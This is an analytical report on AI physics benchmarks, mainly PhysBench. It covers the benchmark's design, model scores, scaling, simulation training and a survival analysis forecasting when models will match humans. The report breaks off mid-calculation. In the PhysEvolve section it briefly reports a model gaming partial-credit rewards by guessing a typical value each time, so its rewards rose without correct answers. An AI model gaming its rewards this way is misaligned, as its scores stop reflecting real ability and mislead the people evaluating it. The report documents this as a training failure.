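*PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result from 11,586 olympiad practice problems. The best model, xAI's Grok-4.2, scored 33.7%, and prize-winning secondary school students scored 48.5%. The start ratio is 69%, so PhysElite begins above the half-way band.

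Two or three students attempted each problem, and Xu and colleagues kept the best result, so the human figure of 48.5% is higher than an average student's score. If the students succeeded independently, an average score of 20% to 28% would be enough to produce that figure. Students tend to fail the same problems, so their true average is probably higher than that, but Grok-4.2 may already be above it.

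The students in the timed sessions also had calculators, while the models had no tools. When Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a Python interpreter on 400 of the problems, its score rose by 15 points. That sample had a higher share of numerical problems than the full set, so the gain on the full set would probably be smaller.

PhysElite's grading is unlikely to reject a correct formula just because it is written differently from the reference answer. Three language models judge each answer, with instructions to accept any equivalent expression and any number within 5% of the reference. The students' answers were graded the same way.

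Faulty questions are a more likely problem. Xu and colleagues compared the text of 800 problems with the scanned source, looked for gaps in the reasoning, and found no errors in the transcriptions or solution steps. Ansari and colleagues' reviewers solved the CritPt problems themselves, which is a stricter test because it can expose mistakes already in the source.

One of PhysElite's sample problems shows how such a fault could arise. The task is to derive a formula for the time water takes to slosh back and forth in a long container of length L and depth h. The official solution derives πL/√(3gh), then multiplies it by 1.15 to fit a table of measurements, and the answer key gives only the adjusted version. For Lake Vättern in Sweden, the derived formula gives 2.8 hours and the adjusted one 3.2. A model that gave the formula it was asked to derive would be 13% below the official value, and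 the judges could mark it wrong.

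## PhysBench: understanding the physical world from images and video

The best recorded score on PhysBench has risen from GPT-4o's 49.49% to 64.4%, which is 67% of the human baseline. Another research team reported the higher score for OpenAI's GPT-5 in February 2026. The record is limited, however, because none of the scores for leading models comes from the companies that built them, and the newest of those models came out in August 2025.

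### Nineteen kinds of question

PhysBench's 10,002 test questions fall into four domains, which divide into 19 sub-tasks.

| Domain | Sub-tasks | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Object properties | Number, mass, colour, attributes such as stiffness | How many objects of a certain colour are outside the plate? |
| Object relationships | Size, location, depth, distance, motion | Which marked object is closest to the camera? |
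| Scenes | Temperature, viewpoint, air, light | Towards which of two objects did the light move? |
| Dynamics | Collisions, throwing, manipulation, fluids, chemistry, other events | Which order of these video frames carries out the instruction? |

Even the counting question takes several steps. The model has to find the plate, work out which objects are not on it, and check their colours. For the light question, it has to infer the lamp's path from changes in the shadows.

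The PhysBench team made some of the pictures and videos in Blender, a 3D graphics program, by arranging 679 different objects. Blender stores the position of every object, lamp and camera, so its settings give the right answers to questions about light or viewpoint. The team also hand-annotated 1,000 simulated videos of fluids, ropes, cloth and balls.

Other material shows real scenes, including about 6,000 photographs from the internet, videos of school physics experiments, and around 500 clips of robots and people handling objects. Another 1,356 questions come from driving footage. In these, an arrow on the picture points left, right or straight ahead, and the model must choose the view that lies in that direction. The team also used a phone to film scenes such as collisions.

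Eighteen graduate students in science and engineering worked in three groups. One group collected the material, another wrote and sorted the questions, and the last checked them. The process took 4,000 hours. A GPT model drafted some questions, but people selected and verified all the final ones. They also checked that each question required every picture supplied and that common sense alone would not answer it. If these checks worked, a model that ignores the pictures should gain less on PhysBench than BERT did on VCR.

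The 12 students who set the human baseline answered every question in the test, about 1,000 in each of their ten sessions, so luck in the choice of questions hardly affects their average. They had a similar education to the question writers and probably understood the questions as intended, which may have raised their score a little. Fatigue may have lowered it, since 1,000 questions take almost three hours at ten seconds each.

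Chow and colleagues keep the test answers secret, so a model is unlikely to pick them up from the internet, as some models may have done with MMLU. Developers who want a place on the leaderboard email their model's answers to the team. But developers can still train on similar questions. The team chose harder and more varied questions for the test from a collection of 100,000 and set the other 89,998 aside for training.

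### Questions about light

PhysBench tested 75 models, 39 for the main comparison and 36 in the later round that included o1. The table gives o1's scores by domain.

| Domain | o1's score | Best sub-task | Worst sub-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object properties | 59.3% | Number, 75.2% | Mass, 49.8% |
| Object relationships | 73.8% | Size, 83.9% | Motion, 71.5% |
| Scenes | 41.0% | Temperature, 95.6% | Light, 30.3% |
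| Dynamics | 49.2% | Other events, 89.9% | Manipulation, 37.0% |

o1 did about as well on temperature questions as people do on the whole test. But the fractions in the published scores imply that PhysBench has only 68 temperature questions, compared with about 1,100 on light and 1,060 on viewpoint. Those two sub-tasks make up more than a fifth of the test, and o1 scored 30.3% on one and 47.3% on the other.

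A model that answered every other question correctly but did no better than o1 on light and viewpoint would score 87%, which is below the near-human threshold. Any forecast therefore has to take into account that models can't match people without learning to follow light sources and camera movements.

None of the 36 models in the later round did well on questions about light, where the highest credible score was 36.5%. The results also show 68.3% for MolmoE-72B, but that is almost certainly a copying error, because its four scene scores are identical to four of its scores on object relationships.

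Larger models also seem to do little better on the light questions. In the open InternVL2.5 family, the model with 1 billion parameters scored 32.0% on them, and the model with 78 billion scored 29.3%.

### Missing examples and model size

Experts examined a sample of 500 questions for Chow and colleagues and found that misperception and lack of knowledge caused most of the models' mistakes on them. Faulty reasoning, refusal to answer and failure to follow instructions caused nearly all the others.

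The team suspected that the models had been trained on too few examples of physical events, and looked for evidence in the training data of three open models. The most common words in that data included "description", "phrase" and "summary". "Direction", one of the most common words in PhysBench, was much rarer. Words such as "collides" appeared more often in one model's data, but mostly in captions that described an event without explaining it.

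The team then paired each of 200 PhysBench questions with a similar example, which models either saw in their prompts or trained on. Scores improved, which suggests that models can apply a physical example to a new case. The test does not show how far that ability extends, since each example closely resembled its question.

Chow and colleagues also concluded that physical understanding does not grow with a model's size, the amount of training data or the number of video frames it is given. In their main comparison, increasing any of these gave inconsistent results. The later round casts doubt on the conclusion about size.

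| Parameters | InternVL2 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 32.4% | 36.2% |
| 2 billion | 36.6% | 39.2% |
| 4 billion | 39.7% | 42.4% |
| 8 billion | 40.0% | 43.9% |
| 26 billion | 43.5% | 48.6% |
| 38–40 billion | 45.7% | 51.9% |
| 76–78 billion | 46.8% | 51.2% |

InternVL2's score rose with each increase in model size, and InternVL2.5's rose with each increase but the last. Size helps within a family, but it takes a large increase to gain much, as the largest InternVL2 model has 76 times as many parameters as the smallest and scored only 14 points more. Better training also helped. InternVL2.5 with 38 billion parameters beat an InternVL2 model twice its size by five points.

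### PhysAgent: lending a model better eyes

PhysBench also introduces PhysAgent, which addresses the two main causes of error without retraining the model. Specialised vision programs supply information that the model tends to misread, and a memory supplies physical knowledge.

Chow and colleagues report that PhysAgent improved GPT-4o's score by 18.4% in relative terms, and by 36.5% on spatial tasks. For instance, a vision program that estimates depth can directly help answer which object is closest. A relative gain of 18.4% would raise GPT-4o's score from 49.49% to about 58.6%, which is higher than o1's.

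Changing only the prompt did not help GPT-4o. Asking for a chain of thought made almost no difference, and asking it to describe the picture first lowered its score, probably because a written description leaves out the small differences in position or shadow that the answer depends on. An earlier system that divided each question among separate modules did worse than GPT-4o alone in three of the four domains. It lost information because it relied on older vision programs and did not give GPT-4o the picture directly.

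The team also tested whether better PhysBench skills carry over to robots, using five practical tasks. PhysAgent improved the results on all five, with the largest gain on a task involving force. Fine-tuning a model on PhysBench questions helped even more. PhysBench therefore seems to measure something useful outside the test, although five tasks are a small sample.

### Training on simulated physics

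A physics simulator can produce the missing examples automatically. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysEvolve*, used one to train Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Their method is a form of the reinforcement learning that helped o1 with mathematics:

1. The model writes a short program that describes a scene, such as a ball, two walls and a pit.
2. The simulator runs the scene, then runs it again with one or more objects removed.
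3. From the different outcomes, the simulator makes a four-option question, such as which wall to remove so that the ball lands in the pit.
4. The model sees only the video of the original scene and answers several times.
5. Training rewards the correct answers. It also steers the model towards scenes that produce useful questions.

The simulator determines the right answer, so the model cannot reward itself for a mistake. The simulator also discards close cases, such as two speeds that differ by less than 0.3 metres per second.

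A simpler version of the method had failed. It ran each scene only once, so in 100 rounds of training it never produced a question about what would happen if something changed. It also gave partial credit for answers close to the right number, which the model could earn by guessing a typical value every time. The model's rewards rose even though it got almost no answers exactly right.

With the full method, the model gained 8.8 points on PhysBench's throwing questions and 5.1 on questions about what a change would affect. It also gained 24.4 points on one type of question in ContPhy, a test of fluids, ropes, cloth and soft objects, although it had trained only on rigid objects.

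But its overall PhysBench score rose only from 52.92% to 53.47%. The training covered throwing, collisions and motion, but left out subjects such as lighting. A developer would need a much wider range of simulated scenes to raise the whole score this way. That seems feasible, since the PhysBench team used Blender to make questions about light and viewpoint.

### The scores since 2024

GPT-5's 64.4% comes from *OmniFysics* (2026), a paper about a small model that handles images, sound and text. The paper also reports results for several other models. The *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor to the small model. The next table lists the leading companies' models first and the small ones last.

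| Model | Date of test or publication | Score | Share of human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | August 2024 | 49.49% | 51.6% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 55.11% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | February 2026 | 56.4% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | February 2026 | 64.4% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | February 2026 | 52.1% | 54.3% |
| OmniFysics-Nano-V2, 4 billion parameters | September 2026 | 50.07% | 52.2% |
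| Qwen3-VL after PhysEvolve training | October 2026 | 53.47% | 55.8% |

A model with 4 billion parameters scored 50.07% in September 2026, slightly better than GPT-4o did in 2024. This does not mean that progress has stopped, because the small models should not count as the latest stage of the series.

The first two scores cover all 10,002 questions, while Hu and colleagues used 9,802, leaving out the 200 validation questions. The table in *OmniFysics* doesn't give the number of questions, but two checks suggest that its scores are comparable. If they were based on only the 200 validation questions, each score would normally be a multiple of half a point, and most are not. Its 52.1% for Qwen3-VL is also close to the 52.92% that Hu and colleagues measured before their training.

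In the same table, the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 scored 31.4%, while the PhysBench team had measured 43.9% for the older InternVL2.5 at the same size. A newer version is unlikely to be 12 points worse. The OmniFysics team may have tested some models in a way that lowered their scores, for instance by failing to recognise answers in an unexpected format. If this also happened to GPT-5, its true score is higher than 64.4%. That figure comes from a single source, and no other team has repeated the test.

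o1's result dates from December 2024, so the best score when PhysBench came out in January 2025 was o1's 55.11%, not GPT-4o's 49.49%. That puts the start ratio at 57.5%, only just inside the half-way band, and the chance-corrected ratio at 42.5%. If PhysAgent's estimated 58.6% also counts, PhysBench started slightly above the band. GPT-4o is still a reasonable starting point because it led the main comparison, but using it makes the start look lower than it was.

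The error rate fell from 50.5% with GPT-4o to 35.6% with GPT-5. At that pace, it would halve every 26 months based on the time between the two papers, or every 30 months based on the time between the two models' releases. Both rates are about half the pace on BLINK. Progress from o1's test to the OmniFysics paper was slower still, at one halving every 42 months. With so few scores, none of these rates is reliable.

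### Why the record may lag behind the models

Developers published MMLU and GPQA scores when they launched new models, so the published results kept up with the technology. PhysBench depends on researchers happening to include a leading model in a comparison. GPT-5's score appeared six months after the model's release, in a paper mainly about another model.

The secret answers may be part of the reason. A developer can test a model on GPQA without outside help, but needs the PhysBench team to score the model's answers on the full PhysBench test. The 200 validation questions are more convenient, but scores on them have a margin of error of about seven points.

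For these reasons, 64.4% is better treated as a minimum for what models can do. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and later models may score higher. The difference could be large, since a general model from 2026 has reached 93% of the human score on BLINK.

### Newer tests of physical understanding

Four other tests give a rough idea of whether newer models have mastered the skills that PhysBench requires.

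*QuantiPhy*, which requires numerical answers instead of multiple choice, ranks the models differently than PhysBench does. *OmniFysics* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 48.6 on QuantiPhy, while GPT-5 scored 32.6, slightly below the much smaller Qwen3-VL. GPT-5's lead on PhysBench therefore does not extend to estimating sizes and speeds. On PhysBench, a model can often answer correctly by identifying which object is faster or closer, without estimating the difference.

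Knowledge of textbook physics doesn't reliably carry over to PhysBench either. In the OmniFysics comparison, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest score, 75.0, on PhysUniBench, a set of university physics problems. On PhysBench it scored 45.4%, 19 points below GPT-5.

*WorldBench* (2026) tests separate physical concepts in four scenarios. On the part with questions in words, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 50.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 49.7%. The paper names Gemini as the best model, but these scores put Claude ahead, apparently by one question out of 181. The paper describes the models' results as only slightly better than chance, but with so few questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about seven points.

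The most recent evidence is from *TriPhysBench* (November 2026), which uses videos to test whether a model can perceive a physical event, recall the relevant physics and reason from it to an answer. It scores the solution as well as the final answer. The best of six models, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, had a mean answer score of 0.50 out of 1. The benchmark has two parts, and in one of them the solution depends on measurements. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better than Gemini on that part, where Gemini's accuracy was 17.4 points lower than on the other part. Larger models generally did better, which agrees with the InternVL scores on PhysBench.

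Models may have improved more since GPT-4o scored 49.49% on PhysBench than a TriPhysBench score of 0.50 in late 2026 suggests. Researchers have little reason to publish a test that current models already pass, so new tests tend to start with low scores however much models have improved. TriPhysBench also requires a model to work out an answer, whereas PhysBench gives it four to choose from.

The same Gemini model did much better on BLINK, where most questions only require careful looking. PhysBench has some questions like that, such as which object is closest, and others that require a prediction. Gemini 3.6 Flash might therefore score well above GPT-5's 64.4% on PhysBench, but its results on the other two tests are too far apart to say by how much.

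## What the cases show together

Eight benchmarks have a dated start in the half-way band, and models have reached human level on five of them. The estimated median crossing time, including the three unfinished cases, is 39 months. With so few cases, the true median could be as short as 10 months, and the data don't give an upper limit.

### The whole record

The first eight rows of the table list these benchmarks. For MATH, ARC-AGI-1 and PHYBench, the start or the crossing is too uncertain to give a single number. The last five rows are partial cases, which began above the band.

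| Benchmark | Start | Start ratio | Chance-corrected ratio | Near-human level | Crossing | Months | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | June 2016 | 58.8% | 56.6% | By March 2018 | September 2018 | 27 | Crossed |
| VCR | November 2018 | 51.8% | 47.9% | After 2020 | None recorded | Over 50 | Censored |
| DROP | March 2019 | 48.8% | 48.0% | December 2024 | None recorded | Over 69 | Censored |
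| HellaSwag | May 2019 | 49.5% | 31.6% | By March 2021 | October 2022 | 41 | Crossed |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 54.5% | 36.9% | March 2023 | December 2023 | 39 | Crossed |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 56% | 31% | June 2024 | September 2024 | 10 | Crossed |
| BLINK | April 2024 | 53.6% | 22.9% | Not reached | None recorded | Over 29 | Censored |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | 40% | 40% | February 2026 | February 2026 | 3 | Crossed |
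| MATH (medallist) | 2021 to 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | September 2024 | September 2024 | 6 to 42 | Start undated |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 to early 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | December 2024 | December 2024 | 8 to 59 | Start undated |
| PHYBench | April 2025 | 59.6% | 59.6% | By September 2026 | By September 2026 | Up to 17 | Doubtful |
| ImageNet | 2010 | 75.7% | 75.5% | 2014 | February 2015 | 50 to 61 | Partial |
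| GLUE | April 2018 | 80.4% | Unknown | By May 2019 | By July 2019 | 13 to 15 | Partial |
| SQuAD 2.0 | June 2018 | 74.1% | 43% | By March 2019 | March 2019 | 9 | Partial |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 79.6% | Unknown | Unknown | Around January 2021 | About 20 | Partial |
| MMMU | November 2023 | 68.8% | 57.4% | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partial |

The dates when models reached human level on MMLU and came close to it on GPQA both come from models that had 32 attempts at each question. CLEVR, VQA, OSWorld and PhysElite are missing because they lack a firm date for when models reached half of human performance or for when they reached human level.

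The partial cases show that a higher starting score does not always mean a shorter wait. The last quarter of the rise on ImageNet took longer than the whole rise from half of the human score on any of the five completed benchmarks.

### Counting the unfinished cases

The five completed crossing times average 24 months. That average leaves out BLINK, VCR and DROP, each of which went more than 24 months without a recorded crossing. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study before it ends, includes such cases for as long as they were observed.

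The method takes the crossings in order of time. At each one, it divides the number of benchmarks that remain uncrossed by the number under observation just before. Multiplying these fractions gives the estimated share of benchmarks still uncrossed after a given month:

share uncrossed after month t = product of (1 − crossings ÷ benchmarks under observation), over all crossings up to month t

A censored benchmark counts as under observation until its last known month. Then it drops out, without lowering the estimate.

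| Month | Event | Under observation | Fraction | Share uncrossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ARC-AGI-2 crosses | 8 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| 10 | GPQA Diamond crosses | 7 | 6/7 | 75.0% |
| 27 | SQuAD 1.1 crosses | 6 | 5/6 | 62.5% |
| 29 | BLINK drops out | 5 | | 62.5% |
| 39 | MMLU crosses | 4 | 3/4 | 46.9% |
| 41 | HellaSwag crosses | 3 | 2/3 | 31.3% |
| 50 | VCR drops out | 2 | | 31.3% |
| 69 | DROP drops out | 1 | | 31.3% |

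The median is month 39, the first month in which the estimated share of benchmarks still below human level is 50% or less. A quarter of the benchmarks had reached human level by month 10. The estimated share never falls below 31.3%, so it doesn't show how long three quarters of them take to get there.

This calculation leaves out MATH and ARC-AGI-1. Including them would lower the median to 27 months if both took their shortest possible times, or raise it to 41 months if both took their longest.

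The choice of model matters about as much. General-purpose models needed 45 months on MMLU with one attempt per question, and at least 46 months on HellaSwag. Using these figures instead of 39 and 41 months, and treating the HellaSwag figure as a lower bound, gives a median of 45 months. This version is closer to PhysBench, where the starting score comes from a general-purpose model that answered each question once.

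### Near-human level, visual tests and recent tests

The next table repeats the calculation for a lower threshold and for parts of the sample.

| Group | Benchmarks | Dated events | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight, human level | 8 | 5 | 39 months |
| All eight, near-human level | 8 | 6 | 22 months |
| Text tests, human level | 6 | 5 | 27 months |
| Visual tests, human level | 2 | 0 | None |
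| Released by 2020, human level | 5 | 3 | 41 months |
| Released after 2022, human level | 3 | 2 | 10 months |

Models reached 95% of the human score after a median of 22 months, or 13 months if they passed that threshold on SQuAD and HellaSwag as early as the records allow. Both medians count VCR only until the end of 2020, because its only score above the threshold is undated. Adding MATH and ARC-AGI-1 puts the median anywhere from 13 to 30 months.

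The last 5% of the human score therefore adds well over a year to the typical wait. BLINK may be in this slow stretch now. Wizwand's *Visual Perception on Blink 41 (val)* lists 87.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in January 2026, and the best score in the September re-evaluation was 89.2%. If the two scores are comparable, models gained less than two points in eight months.

There is no median for visual tests because models have not reached human level on VCR or BLINK. Among the six text tests (which include ARC-AGI-2, because models can receive its grids as numbers), models had still not reached human level on an estimated 50% after 29 months and 17% after 50 months. If visual tests followed the same pattern, the chance that models would still be below human level on both BLINK and VCR would be 50% × 17%, or about 8%. That is low enough to suggest that visual tests take longer, but two benchmarks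 are too few to prove it.

Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) provide a much broader snapshot in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*. They tested six leading systems, including GPT-6 Astra, on 55 visual benchmarks and grouped the results into 34 capabilities, 16 of which have a human score for comparison.

| Best system compared with people | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| At or above the human score | Reading text in images, documents and charts, visual mathematics, spatial reasoning in 2D, medical images |
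| 95% to 100% of the human score | Science questions, reasoning across several views, finding a described object in a picture |
| Below 95% | Recognition, fine distinctions, counting, visual logic, finding a described object in 3D, video, driving scenes, microscopy |

The best systems had reached human level on 5 of the 16 capabilities and near-human level on another 3. The gaps on the other 8 vary a lot, with the best system getting 92% of the human score on driving scenes but 29% on microscopy and pathology. The comparison doesn't give the dates when systems reached half of human performance, so we can't use it to measure how long they took to get from there to human level. It does show that models can reach human level on visual tests, though so far mostly on those that involve reading or reasoning.

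### How little eight cases can establish

Greenwood's formula gives the margin of error of a Kaplan-Meier estimate. For each crossing, it divides the number of crossings by the number of benchmarks under observation times the number left afterwards. It then adds these fractions, takes the square root and multiplies by the estimate. At month 39:

0.469 × √(1/56 + 1/42 + 1/30 + 1/12) = 0.187

The standard error is therefore about 19 points, and the 95% range for the share of benchmarks where models are still below human level after 39 months is 10% to 83%. The data are compatible with models having reached human level on almost all such benchmarks by then, or on few of them.

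The same method gives a margin of error for the median that includes every month from month 10 to the end of the record.

Leaving out any one benchmark gives a median of 39 or 41 months, which makes the 39-month figure look firmer than it is. The median changes so little only because MMLU and HellaSwag happened to cross two months apart, at the point where the estimate passes 50%. Another set of eight benchmarks might have a gap of years there.

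The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but they are not. BERT and its successors produced the early jumps on both HellaSwag and DROP, and reasoning models produced the crossings on GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-2. The eight cases may reflect only three or four advances in method, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

### What larger studies add

Three research teams have looked at larger samples. Only the smallest of these samples comes with human scores.

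Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, published a widely copied chart of models overtaking people. They write that models used to take "decades" to pass human performance and now do so "within just a few years". Contextual AI updated the chart in 2023 and gives the formula for its scale:

position = (score − human score) ÷ |first score − human score|

The first score is the best model score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. For example, RoBERTa's 85.2% on HellaSwag becomes (85.2 − 95.6) ÷ 48.3 = −0.22.

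Our World in Data's version multiplies these positions by 100 and covers 1998 to 2023. Only two of its twelve benchmarks are visual, ImageNet and MNIST (a set of handwritten digits).

The reference to decades can only apply to the oldest tests on the chart. ImageNet took about five years. *Dynatask* (2022), a later paper about the same platform, describes MNIST, ImageNet and the speech test Switchboard as taking "several years" to saturate, and SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE as taking about a year. A year is too short for SQuAD 1.1, which took 19 to 27 months depending on the metric.

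*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers a far larger sample of 3,765 language and computer vision benchmarks from Papers With Code, a website that collected published results. Only 1,935 of them (51%) have results from three or more dates, so almost half show hardly any progress to measure.

For 654 benchmarks, the record was long enough to sort by shape. A clustering program divided their 1,079 curves (some benchmarks have several metrics) into three groups:

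| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

This variety is a reason not to extend a benchmark's recent trend in a straight line. In more than half of the curves, the early pace poorly predicted later progress. Ott and colleagues conclude that progress on benchmarks is rather unpredictable and prone to sudden bursts.

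But the study can't provide crossing times, because it has no human scores. To compare different metrics, Ott and colleagues express each new record as a share of the total gain so far:

relative improvement = (new record − previous record) ÷ (latest record − first result)

By this measure, RoBERTa's jump accounted for 78% of the total gain on HellaSwag, and the first six months accounted for 77% on DROP. The two benchmarks would look almost the same, although models later reached human level on HellaSwag and have no record of doing so on DROP.

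Papers With Code was also incomplete. Ott and colleagues checked 365 papers that cited 20 randomly chosen datasets and found 14 with record results. That rate suggests about 291 papers had records for those datasets, and the website listed 95, or a third. Because the estimate rests on 14 papers, the true share could be from about a fifth to two thirds. Missing records can make a crossing seem later than it was or hide it, as happened with CompassMTL on one of the HellaSwag leaderboards.

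### Why age matters more than fame

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks to find out why some saturate sooner than others. They ignore human scores and ask whether a benchmark can still separate the five best models. Their saturation index is:

index = exp(−(score range ÷ uncertainty)²)

The score range is the difference between the best and fifth-best models' scores, and the uncertainty is the estimated sampling error of that difference. On MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, the top five scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2%, a range of 1.0 points. With an uncertainty of 3.4 points, this gives an index of 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reach that level.

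Older benchmarks were saturated more often, at 54.5% of those more than five years old compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. This difference is not statistically significant by itself, but in a regression that included many properties, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

Benchmarks with more citations also tended to be more saturated, but mostly because they were older. After Akhtar and colleagues controlled for age, the correlation was 0.22, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The number of times a benchmark appeared in developers' reports had an even weaker correlation with saturation, at 0.05.

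Hiding the answers made no clear difference either, though only 4 of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets. It also didn't matter whether models chose from a list of options or wrote their own answers. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer, and Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI as an example. That example no longer holds, because in October 2026 ARC Prize's leaderboard showed five models tied at 98.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, which gives that version the highest possible index, 1.

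The figure of 29 out of 60 depends heavily on one setting. To keep very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate uncertainty using the square root of the number of questions, so a 500-question test counts as having about 22. With the actual number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stay at the same saturation level, out of five, although their ranking barely changes. Part of the effect of test size also comes from the formula itself, because more questions mean less uncertainty and therefore a lower index.

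Scores can keep rising after a test reaches a high index. The study's five GPQA Diamond scores run from 82.9% to 87.7%, which gives an index of about 0.88 for a test of 198 questions. The best score has since risen to 96.3%. LiveBench, a test whose questions change regularly, had an index of 0.99 when the best models scored only about 79%.

The study offers only indirect evidence about crossing times. It suggests that scores bunch together as a benchmark ages, whether or not the benchmark is famous. It also suggests that age does not guarantee bunching, because almost half of the benchmarks older than five years could still separate the best models.

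### Which benchmarks get counted

The eight benchmarks with dated starts have dated scores and human baselines because researchers found them interesting and kept using them, so they are not a random sample. Ott and colleagues found that researchers concentrated on a minority of the datasets with first results in 2018. The most popular fifth appeared in as many papers as all the others together. In a sample of 40 datasets, 35% of the popular ones had their own leaderboard, and none of the unpopular ones did.

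People also tend to remember benchmarks that models have beaten. The chart from Our World in Data includes SQuAD, GLUE and HellaSwag, but not VCR, DROP or BLINK. Leaving those three out of the survival estimate lowers the median from 39 months to 27, so a forecaster who used only famous successes would expect human level a year too early.

Researchers who design new evaluations have the opposite bias, because they want tests that are still hard. Rasheed and colleagues prioritized benchmarks on which leading systems still had room to improve. The share of all visual tests on which these systems have reached human level is therefore probably higher than the 5 out of 16 capabilities found here.

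Some benchmarks are hard because their creators built them to defeat the models of the time. Kiela and colleagues describe one, Adversarial NLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Crowd workers read a passage and wrote a statement they hoped a particular model would misjudge, and other people checked that the statement was fair. Models that scored above 90% on older tests of the same skill scored no higher than 50% on the statements from the second and third rounds.

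When a benchmark's questions are selected to fool existing models, a new kind of model may get many of them right at once, as RoBERTa did on HellaSwag. Crossing times from such benchmarks can therefore underestimate how long models will take on a benchmark whose questions weren't selected this way.

Some later crossings may also be missing from the record because benchmarks were abandoned. Ott and colleagues found many language benchmarks with no new records from 2019 on. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which follows 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, notes that the set of useful tests keeps changing as older ones saturate.

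The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that benchmarks that drop out would have gone on like those that remain. This is false if researchers lose interest in a benchmark because scores are near the ceiling or because progress has stopped. At one extreme, if models had passed people on BLINK, VCR and DROP right after each benchmark's last recorded score, the median would be 29 months. At the other, if models never pass people on any of the three, the median would still be 39 months. The share of benchmarks on which models haven't passed people after 69 months is much less certain, and could be anything from zero to 37.5%.

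### Are crossings getting faster?

The median time from half of human performance to human level fell from 41 months for the five benchmarks released by 2020 to 10 months for the three released after 2022. Taken at face value, this means models now make that progress about four times as fast.

Part of the difference arises because slow crossings on recent benchmarks have not had time to finish. By October 2026, a benchmark released in November 2023 could not have had a crossing time longer than 35 months. A list of completed crossings on recent benchmarks therefore contains only fast ones, and slow ones can be added only years later. The survival estimate corrects for this only if the list includes recent benchmarks whose crossings are still incomplete, and BLINK is the only one here.

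The recent median also depends on which score counts as the start for GPQA. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reproduces a chart from the International AI Safety Report in which models rise from 33% to the expert level of 70% on PhD-level science questions within 15 months. If those questions are GPQA, counting from the earlier score of 33% raises the recent median from 10 months to 15 and leaves the overall median at 39.

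A larger part of the difference comes from how much models had to improve. The next table lists the eight benchmarks by release date, with the number of times the error had to halve between the start and human level, and how long each halving took.

| Benchmark | Released | Halvings needed | Months to crossing | Months per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 2016 | 2.5 | 27 | 10 to 11 |
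| VCR | 2018 | 1.9 | Over 50 | 15 to 27 |
| DROP | 2019 | 3.9 | Over 69 | 26 |
| HellaSwag | 2019 | 3.6 | 41 | 11 |
| MMLU | 2020 | 2.3 | 39 | 17 |
| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | 1.0 | 10 | 7 |
| BLINK | 2024 | 3.5 | Over 29 | 13 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | 0.9 | 3 | 1 to 3 |

Models reached human level quickly on the two benchmarks where the error had to halve only about once, because the human baselines were 70% and 60%. On the three benchmarks with human baselines above 95%, the error had to halve at least 3.5 times. Models have reached human level on only one of these, HellaSwag, which took 41 months. BLINK is as recent as GPQA Diamond, but its error has to halve about as many times as HellaSwag's did, and models have not reached human level on it.

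The last column adjusts for the difference in distance and still shows some acceleration. On text tests from 2016 to 2020, the error took 10 to 26 months to halve. It took 7 months on GPQA Diamond and no more than 3 on ARC-AGI-2. These two tests suit reasoning models particularly well, so their pace may not be typical of recent text tests.

Contextual AI's update of the chart also shows that progress has not sped up steadily. After GPT-3, researchers began to test models with few or no examples instead of training them on each benchmark, and the curves became slightly less steep. Models improved more slowly on MMLU, which appeared in that period, than on SQuAD, which is four years older.

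Evidence of acceleration is weaker for visual tests. Error halved not quite twice as fast on BLINK as it had on ImageNet more than a decade earlier. Assuming a fourfold speed-up would be wrong for a visual test with a human baseline near 96%.

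## Estimating when PhysBench will reach human level

The first published PhysBench score at or above the human score of 95.87% will most likely come around 2030. The chance that it will have come is about 10% by the end of 2027, 30% by the end of 2028 and 55% by the end of 2030. These figures are a judgment based on the record of earlier benchmarks and PhysBench's own scores, and the two kinds of evidence allow dates several years apart.

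### What earlier benchmarks imply

The survival estimate for the eight benchmarks is the share on which models were still below human level after a given number of months. Chow and colleagues published PhysBench in January 2025, so the end of 2027 is month 35 and the end of 2028 is month 47. The estimate is 62.5% at month 35 and 31.3% at month 47. Based on this record, a forecaster in January 2025 would have given models a 38% chance of reaching human level on PhysBench by the end of 2027 and a 69% chance by the end of 2028.

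PhysBench has since used up part of that time. Nobody had published a crossing by October 2026, and the forecast assumes that nobody does so by December, which is month 23. The benchmarks that crossed sooner than that no longer tell us anything about PhysBench. Dividing by the share still uncrossed in month 23, which is 75%, takes them out:

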